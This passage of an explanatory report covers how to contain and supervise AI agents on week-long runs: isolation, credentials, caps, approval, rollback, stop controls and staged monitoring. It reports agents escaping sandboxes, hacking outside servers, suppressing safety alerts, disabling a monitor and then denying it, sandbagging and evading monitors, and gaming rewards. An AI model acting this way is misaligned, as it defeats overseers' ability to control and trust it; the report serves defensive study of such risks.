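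Shorter runs would not have prevented everything that happened in July. Agents that found the message board during the attack joined in very quickly, because earlier agents had already done most of the work and left instructions. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to OpenAI's server using material that earlier agents had left behind. In AISI's tests, too, accounts outlived the run that created them. If agents can leave things for each other, the risk depends on how long the shared environment lasts, so a hundred short runs on the same server may be as risky as one long run.

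AISI's results support persistence as a cause, but also show that the causes are hard to separate. In some of its runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still took unsanctioned action. AISI hadn't explicitly forbidden the agents to involve outsiders, and says it is unclear whether the agents understood that these were real people.

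### Outside hacking tests

Three of the five cases in the table come from hacking tests, where the developer or tester asks for aggressive behavior and removes safeguards. After the intrusion, OpenAI created a test to measure how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness that Codex customers use could cut the rate to less than 1% of its level in the research setup. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing.

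This is only partly reassuring for ordinary users. Over thousands of long runs, a hundredfold reduction could still leave some incidents. OpenAI also ran the experiment on ExploitGym, so the result may not hold for a week of ordinary office work. The history of the Hugging Face intrusion began with a spreadsheet, when an agent that couldn't open some documents tried to break into a server. Broken links and missing files are common in real work, so an agent that runs for a week will encounter many.

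### Incidents that nobody reports

We know about these cases because someone detected them and an organization or user chose to disclose them. Most were noticed because they had visible effects. The agents in ExploitGym crashed a server and later set off an alert inside OpenAI, AISI's agent sent unusual traffic, and Yue watched her email disappear. An agent that quietly read files outside its task might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went looking for them.

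This also makes the detection delays in the table look shorter than they are. An incident that nobody has found yet has no recorded delay, but it may already have gone undetected for longer than any incident in the table. Medical studies that measure how long patients had a disease have the same bias when they include only patients who have already been diagnosed.

The published cases aren't isolated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization made a disclosure on the same day as AISI, describing further attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models to compromise outside systems. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges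 independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many runs produced those 44 incidents, so a rate can't be calculated.

Organizations that look harder for incidents and publish more of them will also seem to have worse agents. METR acknowledges that this problem influenced some of the drafting and redaction decisions in its own report, because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. It wants developers to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

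## Containing an agent that runs for days

People learned of most of those incidents late. Isolation, network limits, narrow credentials and spending caps are useful because they work even before anyone notices a problem, whereas rollback and stop controls help only after someone does. A week-long run needs both kinds of control and makes both harder to get right.

### Ten actions or twenty thousand

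Suppose an agent takes two actions a minute, about twice the pace of the one in the billing job, and starts doing something it shouldn't. If a responsible person finds out after five minutes and stops it immediately, there are 10 actions to undo, compared with 20,160 if they find out after seven days.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Actions | Time to read them, at 20 seconds each | Irreversible actions, at 0.8% |
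|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 3 minutes | 0.08 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 24 hours | 2,880 | 16 hours | 23 |
| 7 days | 20,160 | 112 hours | 161 |

The last column uses Anthropic's estimate of how many actions by its customers' agents appear irreversible. An agent that has gone wrong may take more irreversible actions.

The total harm is the number of actions per minute, times the minutes until the agent stops, times the average harm per action. A cap on the number of agents limits the actions per minute. (Four sub-agents taking two actions per minute each would take 80,640 in a week.) Alarms shorten the delay before the agent stops, and so does a time limit if someone reviews the work each time the agent reaches it. Requiring approval cuts the delay to zero for the actions it covers, because a person sees them before they happen. A stop control shortens only the time between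 learning of the problem and ending it. Isolation, network limits and narrow credentials reduce the harm each action can do, and snapshots make much of that harm repairable.

Average harm can be misleading, though. Deleting the only backup may do more damage than 20,000 bad edits, and it does that damage within a second. Cutting the delay from seven days to five minutes reduces the number of actions by a factor of about 2,000, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

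### Separate machines and closed networks

An isolated machine limits which files, programs and other computers the agent's code can access. The main drawback is that someone has to copy in everything the job needs. That is a minor chore for a job of a few hours, but over a week colleagues keep changing the original, so either someone refreshes the copy or the agent finishes its work on an outdated version.

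A week also gives a persistent agent time to look for a way out, though OpenAI's persistent model needed only an hour to find one. OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services.

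Misconfigured sandboxes may be a more common problem than models breaking out of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In runs inside the company's own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach something forbidden. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. For a week-long run, one check at the start isn't enough, because someone may change a firewall rule partway through. Since a harness can resume a run from its log, an operator could also replace the machine with a clean one every night, which would remove anything the agent had left there.

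Network limits decide which outside services the agent can contact. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends blocking all connections by default where possible, then allowing the ones the job requires. An agent can still send information out through an allowed site. For example, an agent permitted to read public code on GitHub may also be able to post there, as OpenAI's model did. The NCSC therefore suggests proxies that distinguish between types of request to a service, which could permit a download and refuse an upload.

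The longer a job lasts, the more likely a closed network is to block something the agent needs. An engineer can usually list the websites an agent will need for an afternoon, but over five days it will probably need a manual or a software package that nobody thought of. If the network blocks the request at 19:00, the agent may sit idle until morning, or it may start looking for a way around the block, as OpenAI's agent with the spreadsheet did. Anthropic advises confirming before a hacking test that the task is solvable in principle, which would be good practice for ordinary jobs too.

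### Credentials and caps

A credential is anything that lets an agent act as a trusted user, such as a password, an access key or a logged-in session. Narrow credentials limit what the agent can do on the systems it is allowed to reach. In the billing job, the agent could have had permission to read the old database and write only to a copy of the new one. But someone has to define these permissions, and the job is delayed whenever they are too narrow.

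The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the UK, the US, Canada and New Zealand, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the job takes a week, a stolen credential can stay useful for up to a week. The guidance also recommends granting extra privileges for individual sub-tasks and revoking them immediately afterwards, which suits long runs better.

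Expiry mainly protects against a copied key. If the harness automatically renews the agent's credentials every hour, an agent that has gone wrong keeps its access all week. Each renewal has to include a new decision about whether the agent still needs that access. The agencies describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose system checks permissions only at startup, so after an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can still use sensitive account functions. A permission granted at the start of a ten-minute run is nearly always still appropriate at the end, but in a week-long run, an approval from Monday may still be in force on Friday for a module that the agent finished on Tuesday.

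Caps on time, money and the number of agents limit how much an agent can do in total, but a single cap for the whole run can let it use up its budget too early. In the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days. A limit of $500 a day would have made the money last six days.

A spending cap is a poor limit on damage, because deleting a database costs almost nothing. A time cap is better, but it can interrupt the agent halfway through a change and leave a system in a worse state than if the change had been finished or never started. The harness should warn the agent before the limit so it can finish the current step and save its work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. A company that wants week-long runs would have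 to turn these interruptions into regular checkpoints, where the agent stops and continues only after a check.

### Approval before, rollback after

An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. The agencies recommend one wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The operator has to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that has misunderstood its situation will misjudge the risk too. By Anthropic's account of one of its July cases, Claude Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes this account in a letter to the company.

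Requiring approval for irreversible actions means the agent has to wait for a person. At the rates in the table, an agent would take 161 such actions in a week, or roughly one an hour. If a person is available for eight hours a day, two-thirds of the requests arrive when nobody is there. The delay does less harm if the agent can queue the request and work on something else. It can do that with an email to a customer, but not with a database change that all the remaining work depends on.

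Operators can also limit harm with snapshots, saving the state of a machine or database at regular intervals and restoring an earlier one if something goes wrong. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training, so it returned to a version from before the behavior appeared, losing three days of work. It could do so because it had kept a clean copy and nobody else depended on the discarded training.

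Mistakes are harder to undo in a company's live systems. If an agent corrupts a customer table on Monday and someone notices the following Monday, restoring the clean copy also erases a week of real orders. The company has to either repair the damage piece by piece or restore the copy and enter the good changes again. If the system deletes snapshots after three days, there is no clean copy to restore. The company therefore has to keep snapshots for longer than damage could plausibly go unnoticed, and the agent must not be able to delete them.

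Rollback can't undo an email or a payment, because it only restores machines that the operator controls. A sent email is on someone else's server, and the recipient may have read it and acted on it. A payment has changed the records of at least one bank, and the recipient may have spent the money. The operator can send a correction or ask for a refund, but these are new actions whose success depends on other people. Restoring the agent's machine can also lead the agent to pay again, because the restored record no longer shows the first payment.

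Holding actions that can't be undone for a while before they take effect gives people time to cancel them. If outgoing emails wait for an hour and an alarm goes off within five minutes, someone can still stop them. This delays every email by an hour, which matters little in a job that lasts a week.

### Stopping the agent

The NCSC advises organizations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug" (CIR Magazine, *NCSC*). The agent must not be able to interfere with this control. A stop command typed into the conversation works only if the model obeys it, and a stop program on the agent's own machine works only if the agent doesn't tamper with it.

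Most agents run on one computer while the model runs on another, often at a different company. Cutting the connection between them prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but scripts it has already started will keep running. The NCSC therefore advises being able to cut both the connection to the model and the agent's access to the network. After a week, the agent may also have scheduled jobs, started sub-agents on other servers and opened accounts. Shutting all of this down requires a list of what the agent has started or opened, which the harness has to keep from the first day.

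A stop control is also useless if nobody uses it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue despite an alert. The company has since reversed the default, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. If the alert suggests a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent taking two actions a minute could take 120 actions in that hour. An hour is a great improvement on nine days, but it is still far too slow to prevent a payment.

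### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Both companies halted some of their work in 2026 while they improved containment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming its internal hacking evaluations, it installed a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifier misses an escape attempt or unexpected internet access.

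Outside organizations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards against hacking now have to commit to a set of practices. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the keys to the model stay outside it. Before the real test, the model should try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model it has no access, as some earlier ones did. The new instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks, but the old statement would become false, and the model may take that as a sign that what it sees isn't real.

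Anthropic had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a company-wide effort that began in April. The company blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. Anthropic says the effort left out evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents happened.

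OpenAI introduced stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It also redesigned its network controls so that a break-in at one point doesn't by itself give access to the internet. It says these changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

| Paused work | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal hacking evaluations | Briefly | New classifier and stronger isolation |
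| Hacking evaluations of Anthropic's models by outsiders | Until some time in August | Testers commit to the new practices |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks, some longer | A similar classifier, and manual review for some |
| OpenAI's training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
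| OpenAI's most capable models, September | 11 days | Fixes after attacks by its own agents, better monitoring and shutdown |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the restart of the largest run and said some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. About three weeks after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. On 1 October, the company resumed training and internal use of its most capable models, but barred internet access during training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the error to 2 September, but other reports say 20 September, which fits a pause of 11 days.

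OpenAI says it contained the September incident, so the August changes may have limited the harm even though they didn't prevent the error, but outsiders have little evidence for judging this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At two actions a minute, 300 hidden actions would be two and a half hours of work. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

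### Tested, or only recommended

Official guidance on agents is recent and mostly provisional. The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August and is still working on the formal guidance that will replace it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems, to AI, including autonomous agents (Waters, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, 2025). NIST also launched an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. By late June, the adapted controls were still drafts, and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves had drawn more than 200 comments, according to Daniel Vaughan's *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative may eventually influence what large buyers and regulators require.

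Most of the advice applies ordinary computer security to agents, and there is decades of experience behind that. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents have gaps that make reliable validation of their security "nearly impossible". The evidence for individual measures varies a lot:

| Measure | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|
| Isolated machines, network limits | Tested by attack at OpenAI, whose agents got out before the repairs |
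| Expiring credentials | Recommended. Incidents show agents reusing credentials and accounts that stayed valid |
| Caps on time, money and agents | Recommended. Used in experiments, but not tested as a limit on harm |
| Human approval | Recommended. OpenAI tested only how models react to an automatic refusal |
| Snapshots and rollback | Recommended. Anthropic has used rollback on a model in training |
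| Stop control | Recommended. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems but gives no results |

OpenAI tested what an agent does after an automatic reviewer denies a command. The agent could stop, look for a safer method, retry something similar or exploit a weak setting to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it. This is encouraging about the model, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer would stop a model that did try. The attacks on OpenAI's sandboxes are better evidence about containment, because the agents were trying to get out. Those attacks led to specific repairs, although failing to find another way out doesn't prove that none remains.

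### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose

People leave an agent alone for a week so that it can deal with problems nobody foresaw. If its limits block it every time it needs something unforeseen, there is little point in leaving it alone. Suppose an agent has 120 hours of work to do and needs something outside its limits once every eight hours. If it waits six hours on average for each request, the 15 requests add 90 hours, and a five-day job takes almost nine days. On a four-hour job, the same limits would usually cause no delay. OpenAI warns that its safety checks may wrongly pause legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task started through OpenAI's API stops.

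This objection is strong for agents whose job is to deal with the outside world and fairly weak for much of the software work that agents do now. A shop agent can't do its job if it can't send emails or place orders. But Carlini's 16 agents wrote a compiler in two weeks without internet access, because the job needed little from outside. The billing migration would also have lost little by running in a sealed copy of the company's systems.

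The usual reply is to start with narrow access and widen it as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, with more independence after good results and less after failures. For now, they would restrict agents to low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. OpenAI, in its account of its persistent model, also argues that access should expand only after a limited, monitored deployment that can be paused or rolled back.

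Trial runs are a reasonable way to find failures that happen often. If an agent misuses a permission in one run out of five, ten trial runs will reveal it about 90% of the time. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than one week-long run in 100 ends in a breach, a company needs about 300 such runs without one. These would take one agent almost six years. Running 300 agents at once would take a week, but the company would be exposed to the risk of 300 runs to find out whether one is safe. It also has to be sure that it would have noticed a breach.

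Shorter tests produce evidence faster, but their results may not hold in real use, as Yue discovered when her agent moved from a test inbox to the real one. A new model also makes much of the old evidence obsolete. A developer's own testing cannot yet make up for the missing evidence. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic writes that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

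A company can reasonably let an agent read more files after a month of good work, since mistakes there are usually small and easy to correct. Even several months of good work would not justify giving it access to payments or to the only copy of the backups, because the first failure may do serious damage and a record that short cannot rule one out.

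## Monitoring and human supervision of long runs

An agent can fail seriously even if it runs in a sandbox or has worked well for months, so someone has to notice when a run goes wrong. Because a week-long run produces far more actions than anyone will read, developers use other AI models to review the record and alert a person when something looks wrong.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable results

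Most safety controls for AI agents check one action at a time. OpenAI describes them as blocking forbidden actions, requiring user approval for sensitive ones and allowing the rest. An agent can stray far from the user's intentions without taking any action that these controls would stop.

In the billing job, the engineer had forbidden the agent to delete tests. Suppose that on Tuesday it moves 30 slow tests into a separate folder, and on Wednesday it speeds up the nightly test run by leaving that folder out. Both changes are ordinary housekeeping, and on Friday it reports that every test passes. It has deleted nothing, but 30 tests no longer run, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. Similarly, an agent that may spend $90 without approval could do so 200 times in a week, and no single purchase would reveal that it had spent $18,000.

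OpenAI's persistent model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess the outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards. To do that, the monitor needs access to the user's request and a record of what the agent did hours or days earlier.

### The July monitor and its replay test

Before OpenAI let staff use the persistent model again, it built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the actions so far and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

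The person who knows best what the job should involve therefore makes the decision, but that person also wants the job finished and may be asleep when the run pauses. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, without weakening the safeguards, it says.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal jobs. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. However, it did not publish the detection rate, the false-alarm rate or the number of replays. The replays were also inexact, because models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI could not perfectly rebuild the original conditions. In some replays, the model may not have misbehaved at all.

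The cases favored the monitor because OpenAI had studied these failures before it built the safeguards. A harder test would use kinds of misbehavior the designers had never seen. A small test also cannot rule out serious misses. If the replays had contained 20 serious actions and the monitor had caught them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such actions in the long run.

### Four stages of checking

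By late October, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring into a system with four stages, each more expensive than the one before. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms. A reviewing model then checks everything the probes flag and a random 5% of what they don't. If the reviewing model flags a case, an investigating agent reconstructs it and can read the monitored agent's entire history. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

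OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face intrusion with this system running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI took nine days to recognize the intrusion. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay. The September escape is better evidence because nobody staged it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but one success doesn't establish how often the system would fail.

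Automated monitoring seems to work better than waiting for staff to report problems. An earlier OpenAI monitor, based on GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents. It found every incident staff had reported and others they hadn't, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

This design has two weaknesses in long runs. The reviewing model gets the same context the agent had when it acted, so if compaction has removed one of the user's rules, the reviewer probably lacks it too. In the billing job, the agent and the reviewer could both have read Thursday's change to the rounding without Monday's remark in context. The investigating agent could find the remark in the full history, but it examines only the cases the reviewer has flagged.

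The other weakness is that checks may come late. For OpenAI's internal coding work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the harness compacts the context, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A turn can last all night. OpenAI is moving to checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

### Work that the monitor never sees

Even a perfect monitor can't detect problems in work it doesn't receive. METR and Redwood Research, whose July review found ways for agents to escape monitoring, also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more capable agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If problems are spread evenly across that traffic and the monitor catches 90% of those in the part it receives, it catches about 68% to 85% of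 all problems.

The review covered the system as it was before OpenAI expanded it. METR first reported that OpenAI considered all the flaws fixed, but corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still in progress.

Agents have also turned monitoring off while doing routine engineering. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. In one, a researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack while it gathered feedback there. The agent eventually decided that this rule also applied to safety alerts and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

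In the other case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra had a rule never to disable the monitor. It softened this rule when it passed the job to a sub-agent, and both agents then treated the softer wording as permission to leave the monitor out. When the user asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't. A user deciding whether a paused run may continue should look at the log and the files, because the agent's own account may be false.

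OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and nothing stopped the runs automatically. OpenAI has since set its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, but admits it has no satisfying explanation for the behavior. A safer design would keep the monitoring settings where the agent can't change them.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

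Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This text may leave out part of what led the model to its decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that the text can still be useful if it is monitorable enough, meaning that an observer can tell from it what the model is doing, such as whether an action will cause harm.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. METR gave agents a main task and a side task to complete without attracting attention, such as installing an unrelated program. METR described only the main task to a monitoring model, which scored how suspicious each transcript was. METR set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs.

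Monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they saw only its actions and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. METR reports a gain of more than 50 percentage points in its summary, which doesn't match its detailed results. Access to reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that reasoning, or because monitors usually caught the model without it. Monitors often identified actions unrelated to an agent's task but didn't rate them suspicious enough to flag.

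More capable models were better at monitoring and better at going unnoticed. When a monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, its chances of catching the agent depended on how its time horizon compared with the agent's. A company therefore can't keep an old, cheap monitor while it upgrades its agents. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two smaller models, although it had written the monitor's instructions with Sol in mind.

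METR found no convincing relation between the length of a task and how easy it was to monitor. This is weak evidence about long runs, because there were only six main tasks, and five of them take a person 75 minutes or less. Some of the weaker monitors missed more in longer transcripts. The agents had been told to hide something, so the results don't measure how often agents would do this unprompted.

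### A stronger model that is harder to monitor

Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded while carrying out sabotage tasks. It could also deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning.

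OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But its standard evaluations also show a decline in monitorability, according to the safety documentation quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI calls the decline "substantial" in the same documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

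OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. This is good evidence of better alignment only if the monitor detected misbehavior equally well in both models. If it detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests.

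If a model earns less reward in training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop misbehaving. OpenAI therefore doesn't change the model's reward or remove an example from training when the monitor flags that example. The monitor runs separately from the training, so it can't stop an action before it happens.

A model's design may also make its reasoning less readable. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without appearing as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning monitorable.

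OpenAI itself says developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes monitoring as an extra layer of defense but doesn't accept it as a lasting answer to a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions and gets better at it. He is right that catching each attempt leaves the model's tendency unchanged. But an operator who wants to run an agent this month is far better off with a monitor that catches most attempts than with none.

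### One real alarm in twenty

A monitor also needs a low false-alarm rate, because serious problems are rare and checks are frequent. Suppose a company starts 1,000 week-long runs and checks each one every hour, for a total of 168,000 checks. If 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm, there will be 168 false alarms. If 10 runs have a real problem and the monitor catches nine of them, only about 5% of the 177 alarms will be real.

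Small changes in the false-alarm rate make an enormous difference:

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in the week | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that a problem-free run has at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,400 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1,680 | 0.5% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 168 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 17 | 35% | 2% |

METR's 5% threshold applied to whole runs, so it would give about 50 false alarms here. The same threshold would be useless if applied to every hourly check. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* (2025) found that even the best monitor it tested would have to flag more than one in five harmless actions to catch most sabotage.

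OpenAI's staged system is a sensible response to this arithmetic. If a second reviewer dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real alarms, about a third of those left are real. The gain would be smaller if the same things misled both reviewers, which is likely if they use the same model.

### Who answers the alarm

With 177 alarms a week, one arrives about every 57 minutes, day and night. If each takes half an hour to handle, that is 88 hours of work, or slightly more than two full-time jobs. But having one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. Whoever is on duty would be busy about half the time, so alarms would often have to wait.

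Half an hour may be optimistic, since people in Scale AI's test spent an average of 103 minutes reading a transcript. At that pace, reviewing the alarms would take more than seven full-time staff. The readers also did worse than the best AI monitor. Given one transcript with sabotage and one without, they would rate the one with sabotage as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 87% for the monitor and 50% for guessing. An alarm should therefore show the exact actions that caused it and the rule they seem to break.

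False alarms have limited how OpenAI uses its own monitoring system. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at any hour. The company sends alerts for most other traffic during working hours, and it has switched off alerts for internal use of Codex. If an alert arrives just after staff leave at 18:00 on Friday and nobody sees it until 09:00 on Monday, the agent can continue for 63 hours and take 7,560 more actions at a rate of two a minute.

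The obvious remedy is to pause the run first and then ask a person. In the example, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, pausing for 12 hours at every false alarm would take 2,016 hours from the 1,000 runs, or 1.2% of their total time. Without a pause, each agent with a real problem would take another 1,440 actions in those 12 hours. Pausing is clearly better at this rate, as long as the harness can stop the work without leaving a system half changed. At a rate of 5%, the average run would stop eight times a week and spend more than half the week waiting.

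OpenAI is building a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Its monitoring system for outside use of its most powerful models can pause a conversation and alert a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to people at OpenAI, so a customer who starts a long run needs someone to respond to the alerts. OpenAI estimated in August that its internal monitoring system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

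### Where to place people

People can approve actions beforehand, look at the work at set times, respond to alarms or review everything afterwards. For one week-long run at two actions a minute, these arrangements make very different demands:

| Arrangement | Person's time | Longest delay before a person looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action, 20 seconds each | 112 hours | None | People stop reading what they approve |
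| Approving the 161 irreversible actions, 2 minutes each | 5 hours | None for those actions | Other damage can build up |
| Checkpoint every day, 30 minutes each | 3.5 hours | 24 hours | The person sees only part of the work |
| Alarms, as in the example above | 5 minutes on average | About 90 minutes | Nobody looks if the monitor misses the problem |
| Review afterwards, 2 hours | 2 hours | 7 days | Too late for anything irreversible |

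Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. That works while someone is watching, but in a week-long run, alarms and checkpoints have to replace most of the watching.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, proposes deciding how much supervision an agent needs by considering the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do. Stakes are high when an agent handles personal financial data or alters critical code, and low when it schedules meetings. An agent has wide affordances if it chooses its own tools, keeps a memory between sessions and plans far ahead.

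High-stakes actions that can't be undone, such as a large payment or the final switch to a new billing database, need human approval first, however long that takes. If the stakes are high but someone can undo the action, as when an agent rewrites critical code in a sealed copy, alarms with automatic pausing are a better use of people's time than prior approval. Checkpoints provide a backup for problems the monitor misses. For low-stakes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an invitation to an internal meeting, alarms and a short delay before the action are enough. Low-stakes work that is easy to undo, such as a draft web page, can be reviewed afterwards.

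Affordances are less useful for distinguishing between week-long agents, because nearly all of them choose their own tools, keep notes and make long plans. Judged by affordances, almost any week-long run needs monitoring across many steps, even if each step seems harmless. Partnership on AI likewise recommends controls before each action, during it and across steps, since no single control catches everything. It warns that badly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm the people it is meant to help.

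The criteria apply to individual actions, so one run usually needs several supervision arrangements. An action's classification can also change while the work is waiting. On Thursday, the engineer could easily have reversed the rounding change, but not after customers had received their invoices. The most valuable checkpoint is therefore just before the work can no longer be undone, even if that falls between two scheduled checkpoints.

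### Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, disregard the system's output and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

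The high-risk uses include hiring, access to credit and the operation of critical infrastructure. An agent that spent a week ranking job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that moved a billing program to a new database probably wouldn't. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

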